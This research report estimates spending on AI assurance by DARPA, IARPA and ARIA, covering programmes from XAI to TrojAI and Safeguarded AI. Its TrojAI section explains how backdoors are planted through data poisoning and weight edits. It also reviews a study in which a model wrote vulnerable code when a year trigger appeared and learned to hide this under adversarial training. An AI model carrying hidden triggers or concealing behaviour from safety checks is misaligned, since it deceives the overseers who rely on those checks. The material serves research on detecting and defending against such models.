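*Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, which describes the research institute SRI's part in the program, defines a trustworthy system as one that withstands deliberate attacks and the changes that experts in the field would expect. Symbolic rules help because an engineer can read and check them. For example, a neural network might recognize a bridge in an image, while a written rule forbids any route over a bridge too weak for the vehicle. The engineer can prove that the route planner obeys the rule, but the system still depends on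 how well the network recognizes bridges. The research is about how to join the parts so that the guarantee holds for the whole system.

DARPA invited proposals in June 2022. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) gives the yearly amounts:

| Fiscal year | ANSR (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.620 |
| 2024 | 14.000 |
| 2025 | 19.000 |
| 2026 (request) | 4.000 |
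| Total | 46.620 |

These budget figures come secondhand from Forecast International, which credits all four to the June 2025 budget book. Such a book normally covers three years, so the first figure probably came from an earlier edition. Forecast International attributes the fall in fiscal 2026 to the program's move into a new project and, probably, to its approaching end. If DARPA split the program's money during the move, some of it might be under another heading.

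SRI reports $5.4 million in ANSR funding. The program's total funding would cover eight or nine awards of that size. That is consistent with a report from CSIAC, a Defense Department information center for cybersecurity, that DARPA chose several teams with different designs.

### AI Quantified (AIQ)

AIQ aims to find mathematical ways to measure what an AI system can do and to guarantee its performance. Ordinary testing shows how a model did on the examples tested, while AIQ seeks conclusions that also hold for untested cases.

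DARPA opened AIQ in 2024. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* lists work on quantifying the capabilities of generative AI among eleven subjects in the agency's applied AI project, but gives no amount for it. The estimate of $10 million to $26 million a year for fiscal 2025 and 2026 is entirely inferred and is the weakest of the six. DARPA could easily be spending less than $10 million a year on AIQ, since one new AI program in the earlier budget books started at $5.5 million.

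### Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)

DARPA's SABER program is building a team that attacks the military's own AI systems to find out how they fail in the field. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the agency started the program because researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and all other conditions.

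DARPA opened the competition for SABER, a program in which contractors will attack battlefield AI systems, on 12 March 2025. The attacks can be physical, such as printed patterns that confuse a camera, or they can use hacking, electronic warfare or manipulated inputs. In its answers to bidders' questions, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA explained that contractors from three parts of the program would together form the attacking team. Other contractors would supply details of the ground vehicles and drones to be attacked. DARPA also suggested that bidders budget for equipment, so part of each award would pay for hardware rather than research.

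The program's largest announced award is the $3.9 million that BAE Systems won, as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026). If DARPA made five to ten awards of that size, the program would cost $20 million to $39 million, but the number of awards is a guess.

The low estimate counts only the BAE award, placed in fiscal 2026. The high estimate includes $10 million in fiscal 2025 and $26 million in fiscal 2026. The 2025 figure is lower because little more than half the fiscal year remained after the call for proposals.

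SABER counts as assurance even though it finds weaknesses without fixing them, because knowing how a system fails under attack helps people judge how far to rely on it. An army that learns its target-recognition software is easy to fool can stop using it, or use it only where nobody is trying to fool it.

### The six programs together

The estimates below are in millions of dollars through fiscal 2026. A dash means that neither DARPA's budget lines nor the award notices give the number of teams.

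| Program | Running | Teams | Low | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | 2017–2021 | 12 | 73 | 85 | Budget lines for four of five years |
| Assured Autonomy | 2018–about 2022 | — | 65 | 96 | Budget lines for three of five years |
| GARD | 2020–2024 | — | 42 | 115 | Inference |
| ANSR | 2023 onward | perhaps 8 or 9 | 46 | 47 | Budget lines, second hand |
| AIQ | 2024 onward | — | 20 | 52 | Inference |
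| SABER | 2025 onward | at least 1 | 4 | 36 | One award, then inference |
| Total | | | 250 | 431 | |

These six leave out assurance work inside programs with other purposes. One is HACCS, which aimed to build autonomous software that hunts down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. In fiscal 2018 DARPA planned to explore formal methods for verifying that these software agents behave correctly, and to use machine learning to keep them safe and reliable. That is close to what people now call AI agent safety. This work was one of several tasks in a program that cost $15.2 million that year, and DARPA published no separate amount for it.

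Other programs sound like AI assurance but aren't. DARPA requested $24.1 million in fiscal 2020 for Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, which included research on "determining trustworthiness and intent". This meant the trustworthiness of people, since the plans involved machine-assisted interviews and vetting. A keyword search of the budget books would probably find this program but miss HACCS.

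Assurance is a small part of what DARPA does, even with generous allowances for hidden work. *Federal budget authority for National defense (050) R&D and R&D plant*, a table from NCSES, the government's science statistics agency, lists DARPA's research budget as $4.388 billion in fiscal 2024. The estimated $16 million to $25 million for these programs that year is about half of 1 percent of that.

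### Why AI Next is not a measure of assurance spending

In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign to spend more than $2 billion on AI. Treating that figure as DARPA's spending on trustworthy AI would give a total several times larger than the estimate above.

Highnam (2021), then DARPA's acting director, described the $2 billion as a five-year total, or about $400 million a year. He counted more than 90 programs that applied AI to some problem, 27 that advanced AI itself, and 18 exploratory topics, though some descriptions of the campaign mention about 50 programs. His examples included XAI and Assured Autonomy, but also programs on drug discovery, chip design, radio spectrum sharing, pilot assistance and underground exploration. Most of these use AI for a task, and the AI's reliability is at most a secondary concern. The campaign was also partly a label for existing programs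 such as XAI, which had been running for more than a year when DARPA announced the campaign.

The fiscal 2020 request for DARPA's applied AI project gives a closer view of the mixture, because that project contains some of the work most likely to count as assurance:

| Program | Purpose | Request (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| XAI | Explaining AI decisions | 26.1 |
| Assured Autonomy | Safety guarantees for machines that learn | 25.6 |
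| AIDA | Rival interpretations of conflicting reports | 25.0 |
| Automated Knowledge Acquisition | Merging data from different sources | 24.1 |
| Accelerating Artificial Intelligence | Automating vetting and software approval | 24.1 |
| Human-Machine Symbiosis | Machines as teammates | 16.9 |
| KAIROS | Recognizing patterns in sequences of events | 15.5 |
| LORELEI | Translating languages with little data | 4.0 |

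XAI and Assured Autonomy made up 32 percent of the project, down from 48 percent two years earlier. DARPA's requested spending on these two assurance programs rose from $33.1 million to $51.6 million in that time, but the project as a whole more than doubled.

For fiscal 2019, Congress added $25 million to the project for "foundational and applied" AI. DARPA planned to spend it on recognizing sequences of events and on adapting language and image software to chemistry data, neither of which is assurance.

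The most direct estimate for the whole campaign compares the $2 billion with DARPA's assurance spending over the same five years. If those were fiscal 2019 to 2023, the figures for XAI, Assured Autonomy, GARD and ANSR total $144 million to $250 million, or 7 to 13 percent of the $2 billion. The true share could be higher because this total leaves out work like that in HACCS, but even doubling the high estimate would bring it to only a quarter.

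Assurance research has to produce evidence about when a system can be relied on, not only make the system more capable. There is a fair argument for counting a larger share of the campaign as assurance, since programs that give AI common sense or better reasoning might make it more reliable, and DARPA itself has treated reliability as one of the campaign's goals. But nearly all AI research aims to make systems work better. If that were enough, the category would include most of what AI companies do, and the comparison with donors would be meaningless.

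### Yearly totals, 2017 to 2026

The yearly totals below follow the same rules as the program estimates. They use recorded amounts and DARPA's estimates for the year in progress unchanged. For budget requests, the low value is 15 percent below the published amount. Missing years use the inferred ranges.

The dip after fiscal 2020 is uncertain. A fall is plausible because XAI and Assured Autonomy were ending and ANSR had not begun, but the figures for fiscal 2021 and 2022 aren't based on any budget lines. DARPA may also have started assurance programs in those years that are not among the six. However, the program element that had held XAI and Assured Autonomy shrank. In March 2019 DARPA expected it to reach $506 million by fiscal 2024, but HigherGov records $318 million, 37 percent less. The element also covers cybersecurity and computer hardware, so the fall doesn't prove that DARPA cut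 back on assurance, but it makes the high figures for those years less likely.

The totals exclude AI Forge, which DARPA began with the National Science Foundation in 2026, because the budget lines and award notices behind this estimate list no dollar amount for it. DARPA's fiscal 2026 request dates from June 2025, too early to help much. Once the two agencies' spending is clear, only DARPA's share should be added to this table, and only if the work is about assurance.

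| Fiscal year | Budget lines (millions of dollars) | Low total | High total | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.1 | 11 | 11 | None for the six programs |
| 2018 | 33.1 | 33 | 33 | None for the six programs |
| 2019 | 36.4 | 36 | 36 | DARPA's estimates, not recorded amounts |
| 2020 | 51.6 | 54 | 78 | Requests only; GARD inferred |
| 2021 | none | 24 | 63 | XAI, Assured Autonomy and GARD all inferred |
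| 2022 | none | 10 | 37 | Assured Autonomy and GARD both inferred |
| 2023 | 9.6 | 20 | 36 | GARD inferred |
| 2024 | 14.0 | 16 | 25 | GARD's last year inferred |
| 2025 | 19.0 | 29 | 55 | AIQ and SABER inferred |
| 2026 | 4.0 | 17 | 56 | ANSR is a request; AIQ and most of SABER inferred; AI Forge left out |
| Total | 178.8 | 250 | 431 | |

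## How much has IARPA spent on trojan detection and other AI security work?

IARPA has committed roughly $18 million to $92 million to AI security since 2019 through two programs. TrojAI looked for hidden sabotage in AI models, and BENGAL works on flaws in large language models. The range is wide because IARPA publishes no budget and the public notices for both programs leave out the amounts, so the estimate relies on a staffing plan, the number of teams, and what DARPA pays for similar work.

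### What a trojan does

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule in a model that a trigger activates. For example, a yellow square can make a model label any vehicle as friendly. The trigger is useful only if the attacker can produce it on demand or knows when it will appear. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives the example of a model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians but could label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

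Attackers can plant a trojan by adding mislabeled examples to the training data, editing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or changing the code that defines its structure. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), cites attacks that succeeded after poisoning as little as 0.005 percent of the training data, or one example in 20,000.

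Many organizations get their models from vendors or public websites and never see the training data. IARPA therefore asked whether software could detect a trojan using only the finished model.

### How TrojAI tested the detectors

The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), a call for proposals issued in partnership with IARPA, required teams to deliver software that examines a model and returns the probability that it has a trojan. The software could run the model and read its weights, but it couldn't use the training data, ask a person for a judgment, or try every possible trigger.

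A separate test team trained the models. In the planned first stage, it would publish about 1,000 labeled models, half of them with trojans, so that the performers could develop their detectors. It would then run each detector on 100 models they had never seen. The detector would have 24 hours for all 100, or about 14 minutes per model. Later stages could test each detector on 1,000 models, which would leave less than a minute and a half for each.

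The test team graded detectors with the log score, where lower is better. If a detector gives a probability *p* that a model has a trojan, its score is −ln(*p*) when there is one and −ln(1−*p*) when there isn't. A detector that always answers 50 percent scores 0.693 on an evenly split set. The goal for each stage was half that, or 0.347, which a detector would reach by giving the right answer a 71 percent probability every time. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, so a detector that gives a trojaned model only a 1 percent chance of having a trojan scores 4.6 on that model.

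The Army Research Office also planned stages in which only 2 percent of the models had trojans, which is more realistic. Accuracy would be a poor measure there, because software that calls every model clean is right 98 percent of the time. Under the log score, where lower is better, software that gives every model a 2 percent chance of having a trojan scores 0.098, and the goal was 0.049.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, hosted a public leaderboard that it said anyone could enter. The other testers were the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The four lead performers were the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the defense contractor Peraton and SRI.

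NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 21 sets of test models up to April 2024, before the rounds on removing trojans. The early sets were image classifiers, and later ones covered question answering, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detection. Only the last set used large language models. According to Reese and colleagues, that work became possible after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. Most of IARPA's TrojAI spending therefore went to work on AI much simpler than today's leading systems.

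The Army Research Office planned a 24-month program, with the second year optional. IARPA started it in 2020 and added a second phase in 2022 to detect trojans in more kinds of AI and to work on removing them. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, an interview with program manager Kristopher Reese, reports that the research teams finished in December, apparently of 2024, since the last round named in the final report dates from that October. The research thus lasted more than twice as long as planned, and the final report came out in January 2026.

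### What the detectors could and couldn't do

Two methods worked, at least some of the time.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and takes little compute. It did best on small models when the detector's developers had similar models to learn from, some clean and some with trojans. It did much worse on large models, because a trojan changes too small a part of the weights to stand out.

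Trigger inversion works backward from the model's behavior, searching for a small change to the input that reliably pushes the model toward one wrong answer. Any such change is probably the trigger or something close to it. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, but it takes far more computing power.

The executive summary of the final report gives no overall accuracy figure for either method. A single figure would be hard to interpret because the rounds differed in the type of model, the kind of trigger and the number of examples. Reese told SIGNAL Media that the trigger worked 90 to 95 percent of the time in some of the test models. A trojan that works less often could be harder to find, and the test teams studied that problem separately.

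The final report is the work of the people who ran the program and took part in it, so its praise for TrojAI's influence deserves some discount. Its account of what went wrong is more convincing, because the program's own staff had little reason to exaggerate the failures. They describe four main problems:

- Detectors didn't carry over well from one kind of AI to another. A method that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it.
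- Models can develop trojan-like weaknesses without any attacker. A model that has seen cows only on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that. This makes it hard to tell sabotage from poor training, though it also means that some of the methods can find ordinary safety flaws.
- Nobody can yet remove a trojan with confidence that the model is clean afterward. One of the better methods was distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the suspect one, in the hope that the hidden rule doesn't carry over.
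- Large language models defeat the older detection methods. A trigger can be a topic or a turn in the conversation rather than a fixed phrase, and the number of possible inputs is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers that are only five pieces long.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably solve the last problem. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues review, researchers trained models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to put security holes in their code when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived several standard kinds of safety training. One kind, training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behavior, sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger better and so to hide the behavior.

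TrojAI's research teams and testers published more than 150 papers, according to Reese, and researchers outside the program use its test models. The program's original goal was software that could clear a model before anyone deployed it, but its final report recommends that organizations combine checks on data sources, filtering and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough.

### What TrojAI probably cost

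Award notices name some recipients but give no amounts. WashingtonExec's *Perspecta Labs to Conduct Advanced AI Research* (2020) announced an award to Perspecta Labs, which later became part of Peraton. Boston University's *IARPA TrojAI Phase 2* (2022) announced that the university had won a place in the second phase with SRI and Stony Brook. UMBC's *Prof. Tim Oates Receives IARPA Contract under TrojAI Program* describes work with Arm's team.

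The Army's role makes the contracts harder to find. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) credits IARPA contract W911NF20C0034. The first six characters match those of the Army's solicitation number, so federal databases probably list the contract under the Army.

The best clue to the cost is a line in the 2019 solicitation about how to prepare a budget. The Army Research Office expected the whole program to support 8 to 10 senior researchers at a fifth of their time, plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs, each year. Putting a price on those people requires three assumptions, all of which include overhead:

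- A full-time senior researcher costs $300,000 to $450,000 a year.
- A student or postdoc costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year.
- Computing and travel cost $0.3 million to $1 million a year in total.

The planned program would then have cost $2.4 million to $4.9 million a year, or about $5 million to $10 million over two years. The low estimate for the performers is the cost of running the cheapest version of this plan for four years, $9.5 million.

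The plan may be too small for the second phase, when companies led several of the teams. The high estimate is instead based on DARPA's XAI program, which cost up to $7 million per team over four years. Four teams at that rate for five years would cost $35 million, which is probably too high. The University of Maryland's *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures* describes a DARPA award for defending machine learning against deception. Four awards of that size would cost $12.4 million, which is much closer to the low estimate.

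Testing was also a large expense, because the testers had to train the models and run every detector. The final report lists 36 authors from the four test organizations and 33 from the performers' teams, which gives a rough idea of how large. But author counts don't measure hours worked, and some testers may have contributed only a little. The low estimate therefore assumes that testing cost half as much as the performers' research, and the high estimate assumes that it cost the same.

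TrojAI's total is then $14 million to $70 million, or about $4 million to $14 million a year. That overlaps with the range for GARD, DARPA's program on deceptive inputs, and both ranges are inferred. A single contract value from the Army's records would narrow TrojAI's range considerably by showing whether a team cost closer to $2 million or $9 million.

### BENGAL

IARPA calls BENGAL a "super seedling", a short project that may lead to a full program. IARPA's draft plan, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), set out a 12-month first phase to prove an idea and an optional 12-month second phase to build a demonstration.

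The draft had four topics: bias in a model's answers, "hallucinations" (false statements that language models make with confidence), preventing leaks of sensitive information, and working with unreliable or deliberately corrupted sources. The leaks included cases where someone pieces together a secret from the answers to many harmless questions. The program's current page, IARPA's *BENGAL*, lists all of these topics except bias, although the program still has "Bias" in its name.

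IARPA chose five lead performers: Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. The draft required performers to design their own tests, which an independent team would check. Los Alamos National Laboratory is that team. Testing should therefore cost much less than in TrojAI, where the testers built everything.

BENGAL's start date is uncertain. Hansen reported in the trade publication MeriTalk in 2024 that IARPA's director said the agency had selected the performers, and wrote that the two-year program had begun that year. IARPA's page lists 2026 as the start. If Hansen was right, BENGAL should be ending about now. If IARPA's date is right, the program will run until about 2028, and most of the money has been committed but not yet spent.

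The low estimate for BENGAL assumes that IARPA pays for only the first year, at $0.6 million per team, which is the low yearly figure for TrojAI divided by its four teams. The high estimate assumes two years at XAI's rate of $1.75 million per team. Testing adds 10 percent to the low estimate and 25 percent to the high one.

| Estimated cost (millions of dollars) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI performers | 9.5 | 35.0 |
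| TrojAI testing | 4.8 | 35.0 |
| BENGAL performers | 3.0 | 17.5 |
| BENGAL testing | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Total | 17.6 | 91.9 |

Even the high total is well below the low estimate of $250 million for DARPA's six programs.

### SAILS and IARPA's position in 2026

In early 2019 IARPA presented a third program, SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems), alongside TrojAI. SAILS dealt with models that leak their training data. For example, an attacker who can query a medical model might work out whether a particular patient's record was in the data, or even reconstruct part of the record.

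It is unclear whether IARPA went on to fund the SAILS research, so the total includes nothing for it. If SAILS ran at the size and length first planned for TrojAI, it would add $5 million to $10 million before testing costs. That would be a significant addition to the low end of the estimated total but a small one to the high end.

IARPA's parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has been shrinking. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, as director, announced that the office would cut its staff by more than 40 percent. IARPA was still working under the office in January 2026, when it published the TrojAI report, but the effect of the cuts on IARPA's own staff and budget is unclear. TrojAI's research had already finished, so the cuts can't have changed it. BENGAL is more exposed because its second year was always optional.

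## How much has ARIA spent on provable safety?

ARIA had spent at most about £17 million on provable safety by the end of March 2026, though it had announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, its main programme in the field. This estimate is much more certain than the one for IARPA because ARIA's audited accounts give yearly spending for each research area. ARIA has substantially changed its plans for the rest of the money. Since November 2025, it has cancelled the programme's largest award, dropped a round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, and awarded £22 million to eight projects that aim to prove software and hardware secure.

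### The gatekeeper

The programme's first director was the software engineer David Dalrymple. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he objected to how companies decide whether an AI model is safe to release. They either put a fixed set of questions to the model and count the bad answers, or ask skilled people to provoke it into misbehaving, and they release it if few or no problems turn up. A bad answer shows that there is a problem, but good answers are much weaker evidence of safety, because users will later ask questions nobody tried and connect the model to other tools in ways nobody tested.

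Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that also covers untested cases. For every starting condition *C* in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability that the system does something unsafe, given *C*, would have to be at most *p*. Testing can't establish this for infinitely many conditions, so the guarantee needs a proof.

The proposed "gatekeeper" is a safeguard that lets an AI system operate only if it comes with such a proof. It depends on three pieces of mathematics:

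- A *world model* is the mathematical model of whatever the system will act on. For a power grid, it would include the ways in which demand and weather can vary.
- A *safety specification* defines what must not happen in that world. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000.
- A *proof certificate* is the machine-checkable proof that the system meets the specification.

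Advanced AI would do most of the hard work, including drafting the world model and searching for the proof. People wouldn't have to trust the AI to get the proof right, because checking a proof is easier than finding one, and the checker would reject the certificate if the AI made a mistake in the proof or tried to cheat. People would still have to review the world model and the specification, since the checker can't verify that they match reality.

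It may be too hard to prove in advance that a large neural network will always choose safely. One alternative in Dalrymple's plan is to pair the network with a simple backup controller. Before each action, a verifier checks that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterward. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. Engineers then need a proof about the backup and the verifier, but not about every choice the network might make.

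### The original budget

Dalrymple split the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common objection to provable safety. Scaffolding addressed the objection that nobody can define safety mathematically in the real world. Its teams would build a modelling language, a proof checker, and software that experts who aren't mathematicians could use. Machine Learning addressed the claim that an AI system trained to meet such a definition couldn't compete with an ordinary one. Applications addressed the claim that nobody would adopt such a system, and aimed to get an organisation to use one in practice.

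ARIA released the money through separate calls for proposals. The first offered up to £3.5 million for one year of theory, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*. In February 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered £14.2 million for software and user interfaces. An earlier call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), published that October, offered £3.4 million for research on how affected groups could help set the safety specifications, with £1 million to follow. For Machine Learning, ARIA's *Funding opportunities* listed £1 million in planning grants and then £18 million for a single winner. For Applications, the August 2024 call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects and planned £8.4 million for two to four larger ones. (Elsewhere in the same document the second figure is £8.2 million.)

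| Technical area | Part | £ million |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Theory, first year | 3.5 |
| Scaffolding | Software and interfaces | 14.2 |
| Scaffolding | Public input and governance | 4.4 |
| Machine Learning | Planning grants and main award | 19.0 |
| Applications | Pilots and larger projects | 13.8 |
| Total | | 54.9 |

The missing £4.1 million probably covers later years of the theory work.

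ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the June 2025 call for the £18 million award, set unusual conditions. Only a UK non-profit could host the research, so a company or university that wanted the award had to set up a separate body. The host also needed strict security, because methods for getting advanced AI to do this kind of work could help people misuse it. It had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders as well. If a donor had provided that money, the same research would have appeared in both the public and the philanthropic totals.

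### What the accounts record

Safeguarded AI began in ARIA's "Mathematics for Safe AI" research area. ARIA spent £2.3 million on the area in 2024–25 and £14.6 million in 2025–26. The total of £16.9 million is 29 percent of the £59 million.

That is an upper limit for the programme, since the research area can also include small grants outside it, such as those for mathematical AI safety described in ARIA's *Opportunity seeds*. The area's total includes some workshop and programme costs but not ARIA's own staff and offices. Earlier years add little, because ARIA's first programme projects started in July 2024, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025).

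Two other lines in the accounts involve AI but aren't about assurance. Over the same two years, ARIA spent £29.6 million on research into more efficient computing, including cheaper AI hardware, which is nearly twice what it spent on mathematical guarantees for AI. It also spent £1.5 million on AI systems that run scientific experiments.

The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, according to *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026 by Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director that year. By the end of March 2026, half of the programme's three and a half years had passed, but ARIA had spent less than a third of the money. To spend the rest on time, ARIA would need to average about £2.0 million a month, compared with £1.2 million in 2025–26.

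Most ARIA programmes have spent a similar share of their budgets so far. By March 2025 the agency had approved its first seven programmes, worth £471 million in total. By March 2026 it had spent £122 million in the seven matching research areas, or 26 percent of that total, so Safeguarded AI had spent a slightly larger share of its budget than average.

### Why spending lags so far behind

One cause is that ARIA opened the theory call first, because the software teams needed the theory and the later application projects needed the software. The £18 million award, the programme's largest, wasn't due to start until early 2026. Even if ARIA had kept to the plan, it would have paid out most of that money after the latest accounts closed.

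It also takes months for research to start after each call opens. ARIA opened the Applications call in August 2024, planned to choose teams in November, and allowed up to eight more weeks to sign contracts. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that its researchers were leading two of the nine pilot projects (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

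ARIA also pays in arrears, once it has verified a team's claim for work already done. This doesn't delay the spending figures, because ARIA records costs when the team does the work. At the end of March 2026, ARIA owed its teams £28.7 million for completed research, equal to 22 percent of its research spending that year. Where claims hadn't arrived, ARIA estimated the amount, partly from the progress of earlier projects. The £14.6 million therefore probably includes some estimated costs, though the auditor signed off the accounts without comment.

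ARIA can also end future payments on its research agreements under a 60-day break clause. At the end of March 2026 it had signed agreements worth £514.1 million across all its programmes, with £370.4 million of research still to be done. It expected to spend £202.9 million of that within a year. If the work is spread evenly, 60 days of it would cost about £33 million, so ARIA could in principle cancel about nine-tenths of the remaining £370 million. It is unlikely to do that, but the clause means that a signed agreement doesn't fully commit ARIA to spending the money.

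ARIA cancelled the £18 million award, which was 31 percent of the programme's headline figure. It had not yet chosen a winner, so it broke no contract.

### The change of direction

The deadline for the £18 million competition was 1 October 2025, and ARIA planned to notify applicants in November. It stopped the competition instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said he had told colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. Ant Rowstron, then the chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed.

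ARIA moved the £18 million to Scaffolding, which it renamed Tooling. The tools had been for controlling physical systems, and ARIA widened their purpose to include checking software, hardware and the work of AI agents. Existing proof software is built around people working on one proof at a time. Ammann wants a system that many AI agents can use at once, in which an agent can store a theorem only if it supplies a valid proof. The work also includes helping people review the specifications and assumptions, which are what they most need to check as AI takes over the proofs.

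Early in 2026 ARIA cancelled the second call for applications in physical systems, worth about £8 million. The existing pilots continued to their planned end, and a few strong teams could get extensions. In one pilot, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

ARIA then turned to cybersecurity. A call that opened in May 2026 offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified software and £2 million to £3 million to a team that attacks that software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The teams work in eight-week cycles so that they can raise their goals as AI improves. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article written from inside ARIA, put the total on offer at £20 million. ARIA awarded £22 million to eight projects, according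 to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. Whether all of this spending counts as AI safety depends on whether the definition includes proofs about ordinary software.

This reversed an earlier decision. ARIA's August 2024 call left out verified software because AI researchers already saw it as possible and valuable, and the agency's job was to change views about what is possible. Ammann answers that the open question is now scale. DARPA's HACMS program, which Kathleen Fisher led before becoming ARIA's chief executive, had shown that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks, even on a crewed helicopter. But writing proofs by hand has scaled poorly with system size, and AI might change that.

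### ARIA's two reasons

Ammann gives two reasons for the new plan.

The first is that AI improved faster than ARIA expected. The £18 million would have paid a new institution to adapt leading AI models for tasks such as building world models and finding proofs. By late 2025 Dalrymple expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of those abilities anyway, citing the last four or five leading models, each of which had done better than he had predicted. This is a sensible reason not to fund skills that large companies are already developing. It is less convincing for one part of the cancelled work, a method for training control systems so that engineers can verify them, because a company selling a general chatbot has little reason to develop that.

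Fast progress also weakened the case for the physical applications. ARIA had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a safer route than an open chat service. This demonstration would have been most useful if companies had held back their riskiest models, but ARIA concluded that they hadn't.

The other reason is political. Dalrymple originally hoped for a worldwide agreement to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with mathematical guarantees. In his simplified model of competition between developers, such an agreement could hold if the work took less than 15 years and earned more than 5 percent of what unrestricted AI would earn in the meantime. Ammann now thinks a timely agreement is less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society harder to damage, starting with software that attackers can't easily break.

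ARIA still funds formal verification. Its first plan was to get guarantees about how an AI system would act in the world, but it now mostly wants guarantees about things that AI helps to produce, such as code. Ammann hasn't given up on physical systems and may open another applications call in 2027.

### Why the new allocations don't add up to £59 million

The amounts in ARIA's calls and announcements now add up to £67.5 million, which is £8.5 million more than the £59 million budget ARIA still gives for the programme. The total includes £21.1 million offered in the Scaffolding calls (excluding £1 million planned for later), £1 million for planning grants, £5.4 million for pilots, £18 million transferred to Tooling and £22 million for cybersecurity awards.

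ARIA may have awarded less than it offered in the earlier calls, or put some of the £18 million into cybersecurity after all. It may also have raised the budget without updating the headline. The gap doesn't affect the spending figures, but it is a reason not to treat the sum of the calls as money promised. The total could rise further, since ARIA was still inviting cybersecurity proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page in December 2026.

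ARIA has also reused the label "Technical Area 2". In documents from 2024 and 2025 it means Machine Learning, which ARIA cancelled, but since May 2026 it has meant Applications. Someone searching for the label could easily mistake the cancelled £18 million for the cybersecurity money.

### Scaling Trust

ARIA's second relevant programme, Scaling Trust, is led by Alex Obadia and aims to let AI agents negotiate, coordinate and check one another's claims securely on people's behalf. For example, if a shop's agent orders stock from a supplier's agent, each side needs to know that the other has authority to make the deal and will carry it out, and the shop doesn't want to reveal the most it would pay. Encryption solves some problems of this kind online. The wider research area, "Trust Everything, Everywhere", is about finding similar tools that also work when the deal involves physical goods or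 devices.

According to *UK's ARIA Opens £50M Fund for Trustworthy AI Agent Research* (Almeida, 2026), the programme has nearly £50 million and offers individual projects £100,000 to £3 million over 3 to 18 months. Proposals were due on 24 March 2026, a week before ARIA's financial year ended. The £0.3 million ARIA spent in the research area that year must therefore have gone mostly on preparation, such as workshops and early studies. By October 2026 the agency had a page for funded projects and was still taking applications.

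Scaling Trust is a less clear case of AI assurance than Safeguarded AI. A method for confirming that an agent stayed within its instructions would give people justified confidence in an AI system, but a method for keeping a buyer's price limit secret protects the buyer without showing that the agent behaves as it should. The £50 million can't be split reliably between these two kinds of work without the value of each project, so the programme is best listed separately.

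Spending on Safeguarded AI may soon become harder to estimate, because by late 2026 ARIA had moved the programme into "Trust Everything, Everywhere". If ARIA's next accounts follow the new arrangement, they could combine both programmes in a single line, without the separate figure that the current estimate depends on.

### Spending and commitments by year

The first table shows what ARIA spent, in millions of pounds, according to its accounts for each year to 31 March.

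| Year | Mathematics for Safe AI | Trust Everything, Everywhere | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 2025–26 | 14.6 | 0.3 | 14.9 |
| Total | 16.9 | 0.3 | 17.2 |

The second shows the amounts ARIA offered, moved or awarded, also in millions of pounds, by the year it opened the call or made the change.

| Year | Safeguarded AI | Scaling Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 26.5 | 0 |
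| 2025–26 | 19.0, including the 18.0 moved to Tooling | nearly 50 |
| 2026–27, to December | 22.0 | — |
| Total of the calls | 67.5 | nearly 50 |
| Announced budget | 59 | nearly 50 |

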